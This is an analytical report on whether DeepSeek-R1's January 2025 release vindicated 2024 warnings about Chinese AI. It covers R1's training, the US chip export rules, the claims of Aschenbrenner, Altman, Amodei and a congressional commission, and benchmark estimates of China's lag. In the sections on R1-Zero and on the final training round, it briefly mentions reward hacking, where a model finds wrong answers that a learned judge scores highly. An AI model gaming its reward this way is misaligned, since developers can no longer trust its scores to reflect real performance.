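# Whether the DeepSeek-R1 release of January 2025 vindicated 2024 China threat claims

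## DeepSeek-R1 and the week after its release

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, trying approaches and checking them. It performed nearly as well on mathematics and coding as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had released a few months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot led the American app charts, and shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had fallen 17% in a single trading day.

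People who had warned in 2024 that Chinese AI endangered the United States and its allies said the release of R1 proved them right. Critics of American restrictions on chip sales to China said it proved that the restrictions had failed. Some observers thought both camps would have said much the same whatever DeepSeek had released. Much of the dispute depends on how DeepSeek made the model and which chips it used.

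### The company

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou in eastern China, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on the predictions of computer models. Baptista, in *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China’s DeepSeek*, writes that the fund had used AI to help build a portfolio of 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion) before it announced in 2023 that it would turn to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. High-Flyer's head, Liang Wenfeng, started DeepSeek that year. According to Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*, Liang had begun buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, the year before Washington restricted their sale.

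High-Flyer financed the company alone for its first three years. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round only in June 2026, raising about $7.4 billion, as Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. In October 2026 it raised nearly $16 billion more, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, puts the state's share of that second round at a reported 27% and adds that Liang still holds control. Both rounds came well over a year after R1. In January 2025 DeepSeek was a private fund's laboratory, so its later shareholders are poor evidence of who backed the model.

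### The base model, V3

Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage in making a language model. A network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any passage, but it is poor at following users' requests. Further training, called post-training, makes it better at this.

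R1's base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek announced V3 on 26 December 2024 and described it in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It uses only 37 billion parameters, between 5 and 6%, for each token because it is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, and a router scores these for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. The model can therefore store a lot while using relatively little compute for each prediction.

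In such designs, the router may send too much traffic to some experts while the chips that hold the others stand idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which reduces accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score that affects only the routing. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. The engineers also ran much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which saves memory and time. They compressed the data the model must keep in memory while it processes a long text, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data.

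DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in less than two months. Few of the ideas were new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design to Google work from 2020 and a paper DeepSeek published in January 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a surprise.

### R1-Zero: rewards for right answers

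Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model produces answers, good answers receive a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make good answers more likely. Before R1, developers mostly used it to make chatbots polite and helpful, with rewards from a second model trained on human preferences. They usually fine-tuned the base model on worked examples first.

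*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that left out both the examples and the preference model. The team trained V3-Base on problems whose answers a simple program can check. Mathematics answers had to match the known result, and code had to pass a set of tests. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the prescribed places, but none for reasoning in a particular way. The team avoided a learned judge for these problems because, over long training, a model tends to find incorrect answers that the judge scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking. They called the resulting model R1-Zero.

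The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, works by comparing the model with itself. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer receives a score, its "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose answers are scored only on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, which strongly reinforces that answer. If 15 succeed, each has an advantage of only about 0.26. When all 16 succeed or all fail, the scores provide no training signal, so training concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. Changes stay gradual because the method caps how much any one answer can count in an update and penalizes the model for drifting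 too far from a reference copy, which the team refreshed every 400 steps. The older standard method needs a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer will turn out. DeepSeek's method does not need this network, which matters to a laboratory with few chips to spare.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The latter figure comes from the revised paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025; the January 2025 version gave 71.0%. The model's answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. It began rechecking its own work without having been shown how, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

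This result is easy to overstate, because V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked solutions. Guo and colleagues themselves think reinforcement learning drew out an ability the model had already gained in pretraining. Mercer and colleagues note that researchers had tried similar methods two years earlier with far worse results, presumably because their base models weren't good enough. Within days, however, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied a similar method to a Chinese model about a hundredth the size of V3. Using only 8,000 problems, they doubled its AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%.

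### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese in the middle of a thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it wrote badly on anything without a checkable answer. DeepSeek went through four more stages to fix these problems. The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and its result on AlpacaEval 2.0 across these stages. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another language model judges how often a system's replies to everyday requests beat a fixed competitor's.

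| Version | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base, checkable problems only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable worked solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
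| R1 | A last round of reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The worked solutions for Dev1 came from R1-Zero. The team sampled several attempts at each problem and kept those that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more following their examples, and people checked V3's versions. R1 writes its reasoning in the first person partly because of this editing, and Guo and colleagues warn readers not to take the style as a sign of human-like intelligence.

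For Dev3, about 600,000 of the examples were correct solutions that the model had produced after the second stage. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek reused many of them from its V3 data. In the last round of training, some of the rewards came from models trained to score helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these models only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

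As the table shows, the extra stages added two points in mathematics and greatly improved everyday usefulness. They also improved programming more than those two columns show, raising the model's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 1444 to 2029. Still, R1-Zero already had most of the mathematical ability. All the training from V3-Base to R1, including R1-Zero, ran on 512 H800s and took about a twentieth of the chip time that V3 had needed.

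DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, built on open models from Alibaba and Meta. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. In this case the outputs came from DeepSeek's own models, and some of the smaller models were small enough to run on a personal computer.

DeepSeek published R1's weights (its trained parameters), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, modify it, and keep using it whatever DeepSeek or the Chinese government later decides. The permissive MIT licence allows commercial use, and DeepSeek (2025) expressly invited others to distil from R1's outputs. The company called the release "fully open-source". Mercer and colleagues point out that this slightly overstates its openness, because DeepSeek did not release the training data and outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch.

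### The chips and the export rules

Three Nvidia chips recur in the dispute. The H100, which went on sale in 2022, was the standard chip for training the most capable AI models in the two years before R1. Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 for China, designing each to comply with the American export rules in force at the time.

The first of those rules came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, restricted China's access to high-end chips, supercomputers and the means of making advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls it the most expansive export-control action in decades. As well as American-made goods, it covered foreign products that depend on American technology and the work of American citizens in Chinese chip plants. The ban applied to AI chips that reached two thresholds, one for calculating speed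 and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100, reached both, so Nvidia built the H800, which Chinese companies could buy legally. The H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 for AI purposes but exchanges data with other chips less than half as fast.

In October 2023 the bureau closed that gap with a second round of rules, which dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by computing power. This barred sales of the H800 to China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a small fraction of the H100's computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running a trained model than to training one.

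The third round followed on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives its aim as impairing China's ability to make its own advanced chips. The round added more than 140 entries to a list of restricted foreign organisations, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024). It also introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. DeepSeek announced its V3 model 24 days later, so this round can have had little or no effect on the chips used for V3 and R1. DeepSeek trained both models on H800s, which date from the period between the first and second rounds.

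### 20 to 31 January 2025

- **20 January:** DeepSeek released R1, its weights, a technical report and the six smaller models, and opened R1 to users of its website and app. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a reasoning model of its own, Kimi k1.5, on the same day. Donald Trump took office as president.
- **24 January:** Share prices began to move. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the main reaction from this day to 27 January and puts the delay down to the time that adoption figures and outside analyses took to circulate.
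- **25 January:** The Hong Kong group published its small-scale version of the R1-Zero experiment.
- **27 January:** DeepSeek's app stood first among free apps in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares closed 17% down.
- **29 January:** OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have distilled its models improperly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.
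- **31 January:** OpenAI released o3-mini, a new and cheaper reasoning model.

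## What the 2024 warnings claimed and what would vindicate them

Four American texts published between June and November 2024 argued that Chinese AI endangered the United States. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first, and the others came from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a commission that advises Congress on China. All of them wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they differed about how China might catch up and how much chips mattered, so R1 cannot have proved all of them right on every point.

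### Aschenbrenner: outbuild and steal

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) could well arrive by 2027, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would follow soon after, once AI systems could do AI research themselves. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever builds superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. Superintelligent researchers might make that much progress in a few years, so a lead of one to three years over a rival could be just as decisive.

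He also wanted the lead for safety. With a two-year lead, American developers could stop for six months to make sure they controlled a dangerous system, but with only two months they would feel obliged to press on.

Aschenbrenner did not think China was close behind in 2024, and rated its language models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs. A footnote gives a rough figure for the capability lag, the time it takes a Chinese model to match an American one. Yi-Large, a Chinese model, seemed to be in the same class as OpenAI's GPT-4 but appeared more than a year later. His warning was about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party took AGI seriously. He thought people who wrote China off were repeating the mistake of those who wrote Google off when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

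He expected China to compete in two ways. The first was to outbuild the United States. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip cost two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance. He thought China could afford this because making the silicon is only a small part of a data centre's cost. For the largest clusters, he expected electricity to be scarcer than chips. He estimated that a trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts, and China had added generating capacity in a decade roughly equal to the United States' total.

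The other way was theft. Aschenbrenner credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress and expected Western labs to be well ahead in them by default. He thought this lead might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. In *Lock Down the Labs* he predicted that the labs would lose it by leaking key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He argued that thousands of employees knew the important secrets, that the labs hardly vetted them, and that a Chinese company could hire one. Some critics objected that stolen ideas are of little use without the practical know-how of the people who developed them. Aschenbrenner answered that Chinese companies already knew how to run large training jobs, and that someone could explain the rest in an hour-long phone call.

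The secrets he had in mind were ways past the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of useful text for pretraining. He named reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data as candidates. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, another chapter, he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to notice that something looked wrong and check it again. That is a fair description of what R1-Zero learned to do, and he wrote it seven months before DeepSeek released the model. It was a very good technical forecast, but he also thought that China would remain stuck at the data wall unless these ideas leaked from American labs. Whether R1 vindicates his warning therefore depends heavily on where DeepSeek got its method.

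### Altman, Amodei and the commission

Altman's op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", appeared in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. It presented a choice between a democratic AI and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes his view that continued American leadership was "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up and overtake. Altman noted that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, but he did not estimate how far behind it was.

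Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* contains more specific claims. Altman wrote that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on AI's scientific, health and educational benefits to cement their own power. He warned that if they took the lead, they would force foreign companies to share user data, and would use AI to spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons. He asked for better protection against the theft of model weights, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions.

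In the op-ed, Altman also wanted the American-led coalition to make open-source models readily available to developers in other countries to spread the coalition's values. He did not raise the possibility that a Chinese company might do the same, an omission that seems odd after R1. He did want to keep up a dialogue with China.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay Amodei published three months later, is mostly about the good AI might do in medicine and economic development. In its section on peace and governance, however, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and he thought it would probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. His "current guess" at the best response was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking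 equipment. The coalition would use the resulting lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

This is advice, so R1 could not make it true or false. But it rests on the factual assumption that limiting a rival's access to advanced chips, a strategy called compute denial, slows the rival's AI progress enough to matter.

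The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that reports to Congress on the security effects of trade with China. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which it delivered on 19 November 2024. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others at American suppliers.

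USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the full report, gives the commission's reasons. It argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. The chapter describes the two countries as "neck-and-neck" across critical technologies taken together, including batteries, in which China was ahead. On AI itself, the key findings put the United States ahead in models and total computing power, and the United States and its allies ahead in advanced chips. They refer to many "government-led and ostensibly private" Chinese efforts to develop advanced models, but they don't identify a Chinese programme to build AGI.

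The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". That seems fair judging by the key findings, which describe a government that spends heavily on AI and hopes to lead the field, but not one running a crash programme for superintelligence.

### Five testable claims

Testing the warnings against R1 requires restating them as claims that could have been wrong. Each claim also needs an alternative that a reasonable skeptic might have believed in 2024.

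| Claim | Who made it in 2024 | Rival view |
|---|---|---|
| The American lead in AI is small and can be lost | Altman and Aschenbrenner thought it could be lost; neither called it small | The lead is large, and Chinese models will stay a year or more behind |
| China will catch up by theft or by outbuilding the United States | Aschenbrenner | Chinese researchers will catch up mainly through their own work and published ideas, with fewer chips |
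| Authoritarian states will keep AI's benefits to themselves | Altman | Chinese developers will share their models when sharing suits them |
| Access to chips decides the outcome | A strong version of what Amodei assumed; Aschenbrenner disagreed | Algorithms, talent or electricity matter at least as much |
| Beijing is running a state race for superintelligence | USCC implied it; Aschenbrenner expected it later | Private companies lead Chinese AI, with state support but no crash programme |

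Some of these claims are stronger than anything in the originals. Amodei listed chips alongside supply chains and speed, and did not claim that chips decide everything. Aschenbrenner supported the export controls, but he called algorithmic secrets "a much bigger deal". A strong Chinese model trained on few chips would fit his view quite well and would count against the view that chips are decisive. On the state race, he wrote that the Communist Party was probably not yet "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and will matter enormously, but he advised Americans to plan as though it soon would be.

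The strong versions of the claims are still the ones to test, because the boldest policies depend on them. A Manhattan Project makes most sense if there is a rival to race against. A government that relies on chip controls above all else assumes that chips matter more than the alternatives.

### Comparing likelihoods

An event vindicates a claim if the claim made the event clearly more likely than its rivals did. It isn't enough for the event to fit the claim, since it may fit the rival equally well. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Suppose that either the claim or its rival is true. Then:

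odds on the claim afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the event if the claim is true ÷ probability of the event if the rival is true)

In an example with invented numbers, someone in December 2024 thinks a claim and its rival are equally probable. She gives a release like R1 a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if the rival is. The release then moves her odds on the claim from 1:1 to 0.8:0.3, which raises her belief in it from 50% to about 73%. If she had given the release a probability of 0.8 under both, her belief would have stayed at 50%. The same would be true if both probabilities were 0.1, even though the release would then have surprised her.

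How confident someone should be after the event also depends on how confident they were before it. With the same likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3, a sceptic who began at 10% would move to about 23%, and a believer who began at 90% would move to 96%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but they still disagree. Vindication in this sense means that the event should make everyone who accepts the likelihoods more confident in the claim, which is well short of proving it.

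The result also depends on how much of the event one takes into account, and using only the headline leaves out evidence. Take the claim that Beijing is running a state race, again with invented numbers and even odds. A strong Chinese model might have a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if private companies lead. On that headline alone, belief in a state race rises to 57%. Now add that a hedge fund paid for the model and that its makers released the weights for free. Given a strong model, suppose those details have a probability of 0.2 under a state race and 0.6 under private leadership. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.16 against 0.36, and belief drops to 31%, so the fuller description counts against the claim. Other people would choose different numbers. For example, a reader who thinks a secretive state programme would readily publish its models would raise the 0.2.

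People have to judge in hindsight how likely each 2024 view made R1, and they may be tempted to decide that their own view made it nearly certain. The best protection is to rely on the 2024 texts, including the parts that now look inconvenient.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A forecast can come true without having been well founded. Two analysts could both have predicted in July 2024 that a Chinese model would be within six months of the best American one by the following spring. The first might have read DeepSeek's papers, estimated how many H800s Chinese companies bought before US export rules changed in October 2023, and noticed how little computing power DeepSeek needed. The second might sell consulting to defence contractors and make the same prediction every summer.

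When R1 is released, both forecasters turn out to be right, but only the first was justified. She would have been justified even if a fire had destroyed DeepSeek's computers in November and made her forecast false. Her method led her to predict this company and roughly this result, so R1 is a reason to trust her next forecast more. R1 is hardly any reason to trust the second forecaster's, because he would have said the same thing in a year when no such model was coming.

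Aschenbrenner is a harder case than either. He concluded that China could compete, and he gave detailed, checkable reasons: he thought it would steal American secrets and outbuild the United States. If DeepSeek relied on leaked American secrets, R1 supports both his conclusion and his reasoning. If DeepSeek built R1 mostly through its own research on a modest number of chips, he was still right not to count China out, but R1 adds little to the case for locking down American laboratories, which was his main practical advice.

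### Claims that risk little

Vague claims gain very little from any event. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a claim can gain credit from one outcome only if it would lose credit from another. In spring 2025, the best Chinese model could have trailed the best American one by less than 6 months, by 6 to 12, by 12 to 24, or by more than 24. A forecaster who says "less than 6 months" might put a probability of 0.8 on the first of these and spread the remaining 0.2 over the others. Someone who says only that American leadership isn't guaranteed has ruled nothing out, so a fair reading gives him something like 0.25 on each, the same as a person with no opinion. If the gap turns out to be under 6 months, the precise forecaster has done 3.2 times as well as the person with no opinion, and the vague one has done no better. If it turns out to be three years, the precise forecaster has done worse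 than both.

Altman's "far from guaranteed" is a safe claim. His prediction that authoritarian regimes will keep a close hold on AI's benefits could more easily be shown to be wrong, so R1 is a better test of it.

The commission's phrase "ostensibly private" causes a related problem. The suspicion that a Chinese company serves the state will sometimes be correct. But if private ownership can never be evidence against a state race, a private company's success can't be evidence for one. Using DeepSeek as evidence would require knowing more, such as who paid for the work or who chose its goals.

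Other claims concern matters that R1 cannot test. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes an interview in which Aschenbrenner said that the survival of liberal democracy and of the Chinese Communist Party was at stake. R1's skill at mathematics is not evidence for or against that claim. R1 also does not establish how soon superintelligence will come, although Aschenbrenner's argument about China depends heavily on its coming soon. If it were decades away, a lead of a few months in 2025 would matter much less. Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected that its case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed closer scrutiny.

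A warning may also help bring about the danger it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *Situational Awareness* does this by treating AI as a contest for national survival. Suppose Washington had started an AGI project on Aschenbrenner's advice and Beijing had then started its own. His supporters would have called this confirmation, but Beijing would probably have started a project whether it had always intended to race or was only responding, so the project would not have been evidence for either explanation over the other. R1 is a better test in this one respect, because in January 2025 there was no American AGI project for China to respond to.

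### How later readers scored Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner put dates on many of his predictions, so others have since been able to grade them. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the same forum, compares eight of them with the evidence up to mid-2026. Its author, who used Claude for much of the research and drafting, marked three as on track: models' ability at knowledge work, the growth of effective computing power, and spending on data centres, which had exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. The predictions of AGI by 2027 and an American government project by 2027 or 2028 were still open, and two more concerned later years.

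The scorecard rated only the remaining prediction "Wrong". In its wording, the prediction was that open-source AI would fade and secret algorithms would give the United States a durable advantage. By mid-2026, according to the scorecard, models such as DeepSeek V4 were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones and cost a fraction as much.

Aschenbrenner's wording was a little milder. He wrote that open source would have "a much harder time competing" because the leading labs no longer published their best ideas. He also expected a few American labs to pull far ahead "unless they instantly leak" their secrets, and he thought they probably would leak them. So a Chinese model close behind the American ones would not by itself contradict him. The scorecard leaves out this condition, so the second half of its paraphrase is unfair to him.

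One commenter objected to the grade, arguing that open models were still far behind and that investors were plainly betting on a proprietary advantage. The scorecard's author conceded that the very best models had stayed proprietary, so the prediction survives on a narrow reading. But Aschenbrenner's policy of guarding weights like state secrets was supposed to deny China the capability, and if a nearly equivalent model is free to download a few months later, the secrecy has only delayed China. The author promised to change the verdict back to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two consecutive generations of models.

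The author acknowledged that allegations that Chinese companies had distilled American models complicated the question. If the allegations are true, part of the progress in open models came from American models. The author thought this made the prediction look worse, since a lead that others can copy cheaply from a model's outputs is not much of a barrier. That argument is persuasive about the barrier, but distillation would also give some support to Aschenbrenner's other view, that China would stay competitive by taking what American labs had made.

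The low grade on open models seems deserved. Aschenbrenner had good evidence in 2024 that the leading American labs had stopped publishing, and he was right about the kind of method that would come next. But he wrongly assumed that whoever had such a method would keep it secret. Within eight months, DeepSeek had published one, along with the weights of the model it produced.

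## How far behind the United States R1 was

In January 2025 R1 was level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and slightly behind it in science and general knowledge. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, compares the two on many tests, using the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics for strong high-school students | 79.8% | 79.2% |
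| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects | 90.8% | 91.8% |

R1 and o1 effectively tied in mathematics. R1 led by 0.6 points on AIME 2024, which is less than a fifth of one problem on a 30-problem test. On GPQA Diamond, o1's lead was statistically significant by DeepSeek's own assessment. The widest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where o1 scored 47.0% and R1 30.1%. The two models were about equal in programming contests, but o1 scored higher on Aider, a test of practical software work, with 61.7% to R1's 53.3%.

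DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is hard to use from mainland China, so differences in testing may have affected the comparison. R1's scores may also be inflated by contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training text and the model partly memorizes the answers. DeepSeek deleted training texts that shared a run of ten words with a test, including about six million in mathematics alone. It concedes that paraphrased questions could have slipped through, especially from tests published before 2024. But R1 scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after V3's training data ended in July 2024, against 67.6% for OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, so memorization is unlikely to explain its mathematical skill.

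Ordinary users also liked R1. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January in the ranking adjusted for writing style.

### From scores to months

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after o1. The capability lag was therefore about four months if R1 matched o1-preview, or about six weeks if it matched o1.

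R1 matched the full o1 in mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 44.6% on AIME, and DeepSeek had already passed that in November 2024 with a trial model called R1-Lite-Preview. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives DeepSeek's figure for that model as 52.5%. R1 had not caught up with o1 in graduate-level science, so its lag there was more than six weeks, but how much more is unknown.

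In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei arrived at a longer lag because he looked at V3, R1's base model, and counted from training instead of release. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. He concluded that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Counting from release dates shortens the lag to six months, since Sonnet came out in June 2024 and V3 in late December. Amodei found Sonnet still much better at real-world coding, so both figures understate the lag for some skills.

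Release dates understate a leader's advantage if it holds back its best models. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, with a score of 96.7% on AIME 2024, but it did not release the model until the following April. When R1 came out in January, it was level with the models OpenAI was selling but well short of o3. It would be better to date each model from when it first existed, but outsiders can seldom do that, and Chinese companies have unreleased models too. Public release dates are the more practical measure, though they probably understate the American lead.

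Amodei also expected R1 to stay close to the American models only briefly, because using reinforcement learning to teach reasoning was new and every company was still spending little on it. At that stage, raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, so several laboratories with strong base models could produce something like o1. He thought this would soon change as companies began spending hundreds of millions. If he was right, the gap should have widened again during 2025, but if the American lead had really shrunk to weeks, it should have stayed that small.

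Anthropic's tests seemed to support him. In *Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to a congressional committee, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) reports that R1 "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to 6. He adds that R1 was competitive in mathematics but behind on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update, was about six months behind in most areas Anthropic tested. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, and a real but easily lost lead helps its case, so its estimates need checking against other people's.

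### Testing the 2025 models

The US government also found a clear gap. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of R1, R1-0528 and the later DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

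In December, CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The scores below are percentages from that evaluation.

| Test | R1 (Jan 2025) | V3.1 (Aug 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | Opus 4 (May 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
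| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in contest mathematics three months after GPT-5 came out. At repairing software, it was still ten points behind Opus 4, a model more than five months older. How far Chinese AI seemed to be behind the frontier in November 2025 therefore depended on the skill measured, ranging from no gap in contest mathematics to at least half a year in software repair.

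DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-Bench Verified, nearly twice CAISI's figure, although the two organisations' GPQA scores for R1 agree to within about a point. GPQA is multiple-choice, so running it requires little besides the model. SWE-Bench Verified tests software repair, which also requires an agent framework, the program through which the model opens files and runs code. A different framework or a tighter limit on computing can change the score a great deal.

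### Eight months behind in April 2026

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the American frontier. To turn many test results into one number, it adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Each AI model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

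probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulties of the tasks they attempted by finding the values that best fitted their results on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every 200 points of added ability on CAISI's scale triple the odds of solving a given task.

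V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap means V4 Pro's odds were lower by a factor of 3^2.3, or about 12. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), V4 Pro's odds are about 0.7 to 1, a success rate of 42%. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would still succeed 89% of the time, so the two models can look alike on easy tests and very different on hard ones.

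The eight-month figure comes from matching V4 Pro's score in April to the American model with the closest score, GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. American models had therefore gained roughly 460 points since GPT-5. At that rate, an eight-month lag is a large difference in ability, and the same lag would mean an even larger difference if American progress accelerated.

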